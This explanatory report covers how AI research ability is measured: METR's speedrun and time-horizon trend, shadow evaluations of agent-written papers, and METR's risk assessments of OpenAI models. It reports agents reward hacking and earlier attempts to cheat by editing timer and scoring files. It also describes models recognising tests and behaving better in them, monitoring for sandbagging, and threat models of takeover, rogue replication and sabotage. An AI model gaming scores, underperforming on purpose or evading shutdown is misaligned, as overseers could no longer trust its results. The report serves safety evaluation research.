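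Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks that a thriftier scaffold could have achieved the same gains for much less. It doubts that this would change the horizons dramatically, since the agents' progress had slowed so much by the time the curves crossed. The assumed price of human work has a much larger effect:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
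|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At the lowest price, the ranking of the two models reverses. Dividing each horizon by the human cost per 1% gives the speed-up at the point where the curves cross. For Opus 4.8, this is about 0.1% at the lowest price, 1.3% at the middle one and 1.4% at the highest. The speed-up is fairly stable once human work costs $2,500 or more per 1%, but the horizon in dollars is not. The $14,400 horizon is also above the spending limit, so it presumably depends on extending the curve beyond the data. A developer that wanted to base a threshold on the expenditure horizon would have to fix the price of human work before testing, because a different estimate could move a model across the threshold.

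#### How good the improvements were

The maintainer of the speedrun reviewed the agents' changes for METR and judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to adopt. These ideas accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. The best was GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data, which the agent arrived at by studying the timings in its logs. But the maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought them less useful for training other models. Human contributors more often changed the model's architecture or the surrounding system.

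Some of the rejected changes worked only for this exact target, such as freezing part of the network once the model had almost reached the required accuracy. METR regards these as a special case of reward hacking. In earlier versions of the test, agents tried to cheat more directly, so METR moved the timer and the scoring into files that the agents couldn't edit.

The AI news site The Decoder points out that METR did not test newer models such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so the expenditure horizons may already be out of date. If agents improve enough, their returns will no longer fall faster than people's, and the two curves may never cross. METR writes that if this happened throughout frontier AI research, it would count as automated AI research under many definitions, including those in many company policies. A developer could use that as the dangerous level but would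 still need a lower early-warning threshold, which METR does not suggest.

### Research questions without an automatic score

The speedrun specifies exactly what an agent should improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed this guidance in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results as they would conference submissions. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their findings.

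One paper was about whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data. These models can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the old, and the researchers wanted a detector that would raise an alarm only when accuracy had dropped. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for model use, a separate allowance of GPU time and full internet access. It had five days, which the team later extended to six.

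The researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality scored 2 and the one on tables scored 1. The engineering was much better than the research. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered the question expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, but that didn't happen. The team stepped in only to patch a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

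The agents' logs show where the research went wrong. The agent working on tables ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, mostly using artificial data, then spent the remaining 110 hours or so arguing that no detector of the required kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The other agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring ideas but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

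AI reviewers also criticised the agents' drafts. The reviewer built into the scaffold never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they never started again. This may mean that current models are better at recognising weak research than at improving it. If so, developers could use the reviewers to train better research agents. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

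A repeat of the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, OpenAI's Codex, had many of the same problems, so the first scaffold is less likely to be to blame. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, using up the $3,000 in just over two days, with only a few hundred dollars left when it came to write the paper. It did better in one respect, finding a dataset with a real change in it to test its ideas on.

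#### How much two rejections can show

Two failures in two attempts are weak statistical evidence. Even if the two papers were a random sample of research questions, the failures would rule out only a success rate above about 78%, at 95% confidence. The logs are more informative than the grades because similar mistakes appeared in both runs and again with the second model. But the logs are open to interpretation, and some members of the research team disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had settled on a conclusion too early. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that several members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent.

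The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Blind reviewers would not have had these biases, but their decisions can be inconsistent. Two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, disagreed on about a quarter of the papers they both reviewed. A company can also submit many AI-written papers to conferences and report only those accepted. In this case, the grades were so low and the graders so confident that bias probably did not decide the outcome.

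A bigger difficulty is that no person worked on the questions under the same limits. The original authors spent months on their papers, and many capable researchers would also fail to produce a paper for a top conference in six days. Kirgis and colleagues answer that the agents had money left over and that the graders objected mainly to poor judgement, so more time would only have produced a longer paper with the same faults. This persuasively explains why these two papers failed, but measuring how far the agents were behind a person with the same six days would require a human baseline.

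The rejections are useful evidence on whether a model has met a threshold that requires it to replace a researcher completely, but they are less useful for thresholds about acceleration. A company could speed up research by having people choose a project's direction and leaving the engineering to agents, since the tested agents did that part well. Kirgis and colleagues accept that faster AI progress may not depend on open-ended research at all.

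### Choosing problems, working at scale and remembering answers

In all of these tests, a person had already chosen the problem. Even the agents that could choose their own methods began with a question that researchers had thought worth months of work. Choosing such questions is an important part of research, and it is hard to test because it may take years to find out whether a question was good.

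The experiments were also small. A RE-Bench task has to fit into a few hours, and the speedrun model has 124 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. At this size an agent can try hundreds of variants and keep the best. METR notes that it may take millions of dollars of computing to learn whether a change to frontier model training is worthwhile, so nobody can afford to make 16 attempts and keep the best. The tests therefore probably overstate how well agents would do on the largest experiments. They are a better guide to cheaper work, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, where a developer can quickly check whether a change helped.

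Public solutions are another problem, because a model may have learned them in training. METR first started some speedrun agents from a record set in November 2024. Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one from a later record. METR set these results aside and started from the March 2026 record, after checking that none of the models seemed to know about later ones. But the newer starting point already included some improvements made by AI systems, which left fewer easy gains and probably shortened the horizons. METR also doesn't know whether OpenAI and Anthropic train their models on the speedrun. RE-Bench has been public since 2024, so a rising score there could also come partly from memory. Unpublished questions avoid this problem only until the paper comes out, and the paper on personality is already out.

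It is harder to judge whether agents can find something new. Kirgis and colleagues cite a May 2026 report from the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat a human baseline on the NanoGPT speedrun. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's modest horizons, because a large enough automated search might set a record and still cost more than people would have charged for the same gain. METR also warns that companies and researchers are more likely to report such successes than failures.

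The more open-ended tests also take more work to run. A developer can run RE-Bench on every new model, whereas a shadow evaluation needs unpublished work, willing authors and days of expert time for a single grade. Developers could reasonably run RE-Bench first and reserve shadow evaluations for models that pass. An average score like Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1.27, which is above that of the human reference solution, would be a reasonable passing mark.

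## The time horizon and its trend

A score of 1.27 on RE-Bench means little to someone who doesn't know its tasks, and nobody can compare it with a score on a different test. METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in a more familiar unit, the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. The unit stays the same as models improve, so METR can put models from 2019 and 2026 on one chart, and forecasters can extend the trend line to estimate when a model will reach some dangerous level. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart with helping to win support for slowing AI development.

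### From human times to a success curve

METR needs tasks that a program can score. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite it introduced in January 2026, has 228 of them. They come from RE-Bench, the larger HCAST collection, and SWAA, a set of very short tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to writing a function or training a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories), and 31 should take a person eight hours or more.

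Human contractors attempt the tasks before the models do. They have an average of about five years' relevant experience, generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and work as fast as they can, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. People typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of only the successful times. If three people finish in 2, 3 and 6 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 2 × 3 × 6, or about 3.3 hours. The ordinary average is higher, at 3.7 hours, because the slowest time affects it more.

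METR then tests the model. It chooses a scaffold using a small set of practice tasks and runs the agent six times on each task in a separate test set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking and change the scores where necessary. This produces a long list of successes and failures, each with a human time attached, and METR fits a logistic curve to it:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

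Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. METR estimates α and β separately for each model. A higher α means a higher chance of success on short tasks, and a higher β means that the chance falls faster as tasks get longer. METR groups similar tasks into families and reduces the weight of large families so that a model can't gain too much from being good at one kind of problem.

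At the 50% horizon, the odds of success are 1 to 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so *t*₅₀ = 2^(α/β). At the 80% horizon, the odds are 4 to 1, so *t*₈₀ = 2^((α − ln 4)/β).

For Claude Opus 4.5, METR first published a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, which is 3.42 doublings. Over those 3.42 doublings the logarithm of the odds falls by ln 4, or 1.386, so β is 1.386/3.42, or about 0.41, and α is about 3.3. Each time the task doubles in length, the model's odds of success shrink by a third. The fitted curve gives these chances of success:

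| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

This is a very gentle slope. The model fails about one in 28 tasks that take a person a minute, but it should complete a third of those that take 16 hours. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler curve, in which an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of human work. The 80% horizon would then always be about 32% of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5, and the model would complete only 10% of 16-hour tasks. The choice of curve matters most for long tasks, where METR has the least data to check which curve fits.

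### What the number does not mean

A time horizon measures the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person, not by how long the model runs. A model with a 16-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person 16 hours, and it might do so in two. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and look things up less. A long run isn't evidence of a long horizon, since an agent could spend a whole day failing at a task that takes a person an hour.

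The task also has to be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system where each fix exposes another fault.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its horizon at the time. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts at a task would have been 99.9%. Because GPT-5 always failed on a third of the tasks, repeated attempts can't raise its success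 rate much above two-thirds. A developer worried about an agent that keeps retrying would need to know what share of tasks it always fails, as well as its horizon.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The first four rows with intervals in minutes and the Opus 4.5 row come from the table METR published with Time Horizon 1.1. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures for Opus 4.6.

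| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
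| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | too long for the suite to measure |

The horizon given here for Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, up from an earlier estimate of 289, because METR changed its task suite. In January 2026 it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring contained errors, or agents could easily cheat on them. METR also switched to new testing software, which made less difference. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Most of the new values lie within the old confidence intervals, but the changes show how much a horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite.

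In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the table's January figures for newer models may be a little high. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress if horizons double every 89 days.

METR published a new version of the chart on 20 November 2026, with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon in September was about 1.7 doublings above that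 of Opus 4.6 in February, or one doubling every 120 days. This is only a rough check on the 3.6-month figure, because METR measured the two models on different task suites.

### Which doubling time

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and might have been growing faster since 2024. METR's later figures depend on the suite and on the year in which the trend line starts:

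| Start of the trend | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The revised suite made no difference to the longest trend, partly because METR never retested the oldest models and used their original values in both trend lines. It did change the more recent trends. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 were released 877 days apart. On the original suite their horizons were 5.4 and 138 minutes, which is 4.7 doublings, or one every 188 days. On the revised suite they were 3.5 and 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 148 days. The whole difference comes from how METR tested the models, since the models and their release dates were the same.

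The starting year matters even more. A line that starts in 2024 rests on few models, and METR gives no confidence interval for its 89-day figure, whereas the 131-day figure has one of 107 to 161 days. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated doubling times of about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). He had thought that a burst of very fast progress might already have produced an eight-hour horizon, but GPT-5 was well short of that. Six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours.

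Nguyen and Fithian also question whether every doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 models on the 228 tasks and estimated the shape of this relationship from the data. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed fairly steadily again. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their version was also better than METR's at predicting results that had not been used to fit it.

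They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result is a reason to be careful with the 89-day figure. On METR's revised suite, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of only about five minutes, and by the end of that year o1 had reached 40 minutes. A trend that starts in 2024 therefore includes the range where doubling was easier. Horizons are now far above that range, so a future doubling may take longer than the recent average, unless progress itself has sped up.

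### From a trend to a threshold date

If the trend continues, the time until models reach a target horizon is the number of doublings needed multiplied by the doubling time. Suppose a developer decides that a model would be dangerous once it could do a month's work, which is about 167 hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, so the target is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away.

| Doubling time | Time from 12 to 167 hours | Date, counting from the release of Opus 4.6 |
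|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 340 days | January 2027 |
| 131 days | about 500 days | June 2027 |
| 196 days | about 750 days | February 2028 |

The starting value is also uncertain. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the target was 5.1 doublings away, which would take 450 days at the fastest rate. If it was 66 hours, reaching the target would take about 120 days at the same rate. With the November figures, 40 hours and a doubling every 3.6 months, the date is around April 2027.

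*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits a line through the frontier models with horizons of 16 hours or less, which makes the result less dependent on any single model. It extends the line to estimate when horizons will reach a human workday, week, month and year. To get a range for each date, it repeats the fit 10,000 times with different random selections of the models. The range reflects how much the dates depend on which models are in the data. It doesn't include the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks, which can be large, as the January revision showed.

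All these calculations also assume that the trend continues. METR compared an exponential curve with a straight line and a hyperbola, which eventually rises faster than an exponential, and found that the exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better. It didn't fit a curve that eventually levels off, because it had seen no sign of a slowdown and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and gives very little indication of where it will level off. These are fair reasons not to choose such a curve, but the data can't rule out a later levelling-off.

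The faster time horizons double, the lower the early-warning threshold has to be. In the earlier example of a developer that tests every three months, a model could improve for nine months before its safeguards were ready. In that time, horizons would grow 8.4-fold if they doubled every 89 days and 2.6-fold if they doubled every 196 days. For a dangerous level of 167 hours, the early-warning threshold would have to be about 20 hours at the faster rate and 63 hours at the slower one. Neither threshold was measurable on Time Horizon 1.1, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

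To use the trend line to predict when AI will reach a capability threshold, someone would also have to show that a particular horizon corresponds to that threshold. Company thresholds describe things like replacing a researcher or speeding up AI progress several times over. METR has named horizons that it would find concerning in its own risk judgements, but a horizon of one working month is just a round number that people find easy to picture.

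### Too few long tasks

METR can estimate a model's time horizon well only if the model succeeds on some tasks and fails on others of a similar length. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few failures to help it set an upper limit. Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

A made-up example shows how sensitive the result becomes. Suppose the suite contains ten tasks of about 16 hours and a model's curve has the same slope as Opus 4.5's. The model's horizon is 16 hours if it solves five tasks, 32 hours if it solves six, and 68 hours if it solves seven. Two extra successes, which could easily be luck or two faulty tasks, would look like two doublings in the horizon.

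METR's main remedy has been to add longer tasks. It increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which lowered the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Models caught up with the new suite within months. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it attached the warning about values above 16 hours, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it later gave three values and called none of them robust. The November update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones, which again raises the limit of what the suite can measure.

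Until models reach the new limit, a developer with a horizon threshold still has to decide whether to compare the threshold with the estimate or with the upper end of the interval. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours would have been well below a 40-hour threshold, but the upper end of its interval, 66 hours, would have been well above it. A rule-out evaluation should use the upper end, since the aim is to show that the model can't be dangerous. But a developer that did this with a nearly saturated suite would have to treat almost every new frontier model as potentially over the threshold.

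### Estimated human times

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the lengths of the rest. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks in the whole suite have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. METR is therefore least certain about the lengths of the long tasks, which matter most for current models.

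The forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much such errors could affect the results. METR treats each human time as exactly known, whereas this reanalysis allowed for the small number of attempts, failed attempts and guessed times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. AI wrote nearly all the code, so someone should check it before relying on the exact figures.

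It makes sense that the trend is steadier than the individual values. If METR overestimated every human time by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the trend would keep its slope. An error in only the long tasks would affect the trend. For example, if METR's times were twice as long as they should be for long tasks but right for short ones, correcting them would leave GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and cut Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to 6. The average doubling time between the two models would rise from about 138 days to 158. Such an error could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

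In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that the human testers were a very small and biased sample, drawn from the researchers' peers. METR says that most of its contractors attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Such people may well work faster than ordinary engineers, which would shorten the models' measured horizons. But METR also expects its contractors to take longer than professionals who work on a project every day, because the contractors have never seen it before. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee. An experienced researcher inside an AI company, the person a threshold on research automation is usually about, might need much less time.

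### Success half of the time

Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is an arbitrary and low standard. He accepts that Claude Mythos Preview does well on METR's suite at that level, but says there would be plenty of room left for improvement if METR demanded 80%, and even more at 95%. The figures partly support him, since Mythos had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, well within the range the suite could measure. But if that horizon doubled every 89 days, it would reach 16 hours in only about six months.

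METR replies that it can't measure much higher success rates accurately, because it would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. For example, if the curve for Opus 4.5 held at very high success rates, the model's 99% horizon would be only about 7 seconds, and a single badly written task could change the result. METR adds that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and it expects a similar trend at higher success rates.

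That similarity is weaker evidence than it seems. Nguyen and Fithian report that using the same slope for every model's curve, an approach first tried in a research note for METR, predicts results better than METR's usual version on 11 of 12 measures. If all models share one slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon. The two lines are then necessarily parallel, so comparing them adds no information about reliability.

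Forecasts depend heavily on the success rate required. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was 3.4 doublings below the 50% horizon, so requiring 80% would delay any threshold date by about 300 days at the fast rate and 670 at the slow one. Which level to use depends on the danger. If an AI company can check an agent's work easily, by running a program to see whether it is faster, a 50% success rate is enough to save a lot of work. If mistakes can stay hidden for weeks, as in a large training run, even 80% may be too low for anyone to hand the job to an agent.

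### Tidy tasks and messy work

Witkin's main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, and he takes much of it from METR's own paper. A program scores every task, so none needs much judgement about what a good answer would be. The agents don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, they rarely have to conserve a limited resource, and their mistakes seldom do lasting harm. Lee adds that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, goals can change, and people can disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

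METR accepts most of this. It says that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original suite, and that their performance drops substantially when a person judges the whole piece of work instead of a program scoring it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also covers other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed greatly, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. No single figure can therefore describe what AI can do, though this matters less for a threshold on AI research, much of which is software engineering.

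Training makes the problem worse because developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from a score. This works best where a program can supply the score, and METR's suite consists entirely of such tasks. Models may therefore be improving faster on the suite than on work that programs can't score. METR tested this in its November update by including tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change and wasn't surprised by the results, but thought researchers still had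 much more to do.

Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published on the same day as METR's update, compared the trend with records of real work at two AI companies. In data from Google, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes. For OpenAI, he estimated 16 minutes, after raising the company's figure to allow for ambiguous instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools. The 80% horizons expected from the models' scores on a capabilities index were much longer, at roughly 6 hours for Google (41 times as long) and 9 hours for OpenAI (33 times as long).

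Naam estimated those longer values using a rule of thumb that an 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. They are not METR measurements, and some of the gap could come from the rule. The two sides also measure human time differently. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert who knows the subject could be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. If that is right, the real difference in ability shrinks to a factor of three or four, or about two doublings. Even that difference is too large to treat a week-long horizon as the ability to do a week of a researcher's job.

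A constant gap would only delay the date when a threshold is reached. A 33-fold gap would take five more doublings to close, or about 450 days at the fast rate and 990 at the slow one. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts had implied. If he is right, the doubling time itself doesn't apply to real research, and extending METR's trend line would give dates that are increasingly too early. But June to October is a short period, and whether the gap is widening may depend on the success rate used. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, to 46%.

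Records of real work are more relevant to a research threshold, but companies choose different tasks and estimate their lengths differently. As agents improve, researchers also give them harder work, which could hold down the success rate. METR can run the same tasks on every company's models and repeat them on the next generation, so its suite is better for telling which model is ahead and roughly how fast the frontier is moving. But a company that wants to set a threshold at a particular horizon would need its own records to find out how much real research a model with that horizon can do.

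## METR's risk judgements on GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol

A time horizon can guide a safety decision only if someone has decided what length would be worrying. METR set such a threshold in August 2025, when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. It later assessed two more OpenAI models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Each assessment combined the horizon with other evidence, including information from OpenAI and the models' written reasoning.

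METR was looking for abilities that could lead to an AI takeover, in which AI systems take control away from people. In its assessment of Codex-Max, METR concentrated on two of them:

- AI research automation, meaning that AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold compared with having no AI help, or causes a rapid intelligence explosion in some other way
- rogue replication, METR's name for autonomous replication by AI systems that can evade shutdown

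For GPT-5, METR also considered whether the model could sabotage AI development or mislead researchers about its abilities. METR left general sabotage out of the Codex-Max assessment because it had struggled to decide which kinds to cover, and because a convincing answer might require working much more closely with the developer.

### The margin for GPT-5

METR said it would become concerned at a 50% horizon of around 40 hours or an 80% horizon of around 8 hours. Its reasoning was that a dangerous system would often have to do things that take people weeks. Other warning signs would have been a major new ability, or reasoning text that concealed its meaning. GPT-5 was well below both horizons:

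| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon | Concerning horizon | Ratio | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | about 40 hours | 17.5 | 4.1 |
| 80% | 26 minutes | about 8 hours | 18.5 | 4.2 |

The margin was also much larger than the statistical uncertainty. OpenAI gives a confidence interval of 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes for the 50% horizon, and 40 hours is almost nine times its upper bound. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up researchers more than tenfold, replicate on its own, or strategically mislead researchers or sabotage their work.

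METR set the concerning horizons by judging how hard dangerous work is. It had no experiment showing that research speeds up tenfold once the horizon reaches 40 hours. The exact level made little difference to the verdict on GPT-5, because 40 hours was 17.5 times GPT-5's horizon and METR would have reached the same conclusion with a level of 20 hours. The level would matter much more for a model with a 15-hour horizon.

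The 4.1 doublings would take about 29 months at one every seven months, or about 17 months at one every four. Faisal's report that GPT-6 Astra could do about a working week of human work suggests that an OpenAI model reached the 50% level in September 2026, only 13 months after GPT-5. The comparison is rough because METR measured the two models on different task suites. On the suite METR introduced in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes, which would have reduced the margin from a factor of 17.5 to about 11.

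### OpenAI's answers to the checklist

A low score is reassuring only if the model was trying and the evaluators knew how to get its best performance. METR could not establish this for GPT-5 from the tests alone, so it gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about how the company had trained and used the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

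The table below summarises the main assumptions. METR added the last two for Codex-Max. The right-hand column shows which part of the argument would be unsupported if OpenAI's answer were false.

| METR's assumption | OpenAI's answer | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information | OpenAI had not suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The horizon as a measure of ability, and the use of reasoning text to look for deception |
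| The model was not suddenly much better at sabotage or deliberate underperformance | Its measured abilities fitted the trend in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think its reasoning was harder to monitor | The conclusion that the model could not strategically mislead its testers |
| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and was not withholding any technique that drastically improved performance | The margins for research automation and replication |
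| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to undermine evidence or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety work and kept some human oversight of security-critical tasks | Confidence that the model had not interfered with the evidence |
| METR's upper limit for future horizons was reasonable | OpenAI supplied confidential information | The forecast for later models |

A false answer would not always have changed METR's conclusions. If OpenAI had overlooked a tool that doubled GPT-5's time horizon, the horizon METR considered concerning would still have been almost nine times as long. But if training had taught the model to hide its abilities, METR would not have known how far its measurement was from the true horizon, and its conclusions about research automation and replication would have had little support.

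OpenAI's answer about techniques also changed. It said that it knew of no elicitation technique or internal tool that drastically improved GPT-5's performance, but for Codex-Max it said that it had shared any such technique with METR. Such techniques may therefore exist for Codex-Max, so the second answer is reassuring only if METR used them well.

METR assumed the Codex-Max answers were true and did not independently verify them. Readers of the GPT-5 report can't check the exact wording behind its account of the checklist. Sato, replying to questions about the report, said METR had removed some details and specific language from that account, along with some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. He said none of the removals affected the conclusions.

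### Looking for deliberate underperformance

OpenAI gave METR access to the reasoning that GPT-5 writes before it answers. METR used this to look for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. It had another model, o4-mini, review 789 runs, and the review found no clear evidence of it.

METR found evaluation awareness in GPT-5. In one run, the model identified its task as METR's "Fix Embedding" challenge, the RE-Bench task with a corrupted language model. In other runs, it recognised that it was being tested but named the wrong test or organisation. It sometimes changed its approach to suit the kind of evaluation it thought it was in. A model that knows it is being tested could do worse on purpose, but METR thought that faking results consistently without leaving signs in its reasoning was probably far beyond GPT-5's abilities.

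For Codex-Max, METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning. A monitor based on GPT-5 reviewed 51 of them and flagged seven, all false alarms. METR staff read the other 30 and also found no sandbagging. In an earlier test, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If Codex-Max had reasoned about sandbagging in 2% of its runs, a monitor with that detection rate would still have had a 44% chance of finding nothing in 51 transcripts. The sample was therefore too small to reliably detect rare sandbagging, though it was large enough to detect frequent sandbagging.

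METR also relied on OpenAI's expectations and other benchmark scores, which pointed to the same modest improvement. A model would have had to underperform consistently on all of these tests to hide a larger one. But this agreement is less reassuring if models recognise most tests. METR writes in *Progress Report December* (2026), which covers the following winter, that AI systems typically know when they are being tested and behave better in tests, and that capable models may also moderate their performance.

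### Could METR have underestimated Codex-Max?

Codex-Max, a version of GPT-5.1 designed for coding, had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR looked for ordinary mistakes that might have made this figure too low.

METR gave the model up to 32 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, METR's largest budget so far, but going beyond 5 million helped only a little. METR also tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, which produced an estimated horizon of less than an hour, and a simple scaffold that summarised earlier work to save space. Both appeared to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, although the comparison was inexact because METR couldn't run them on the same set of tasks.

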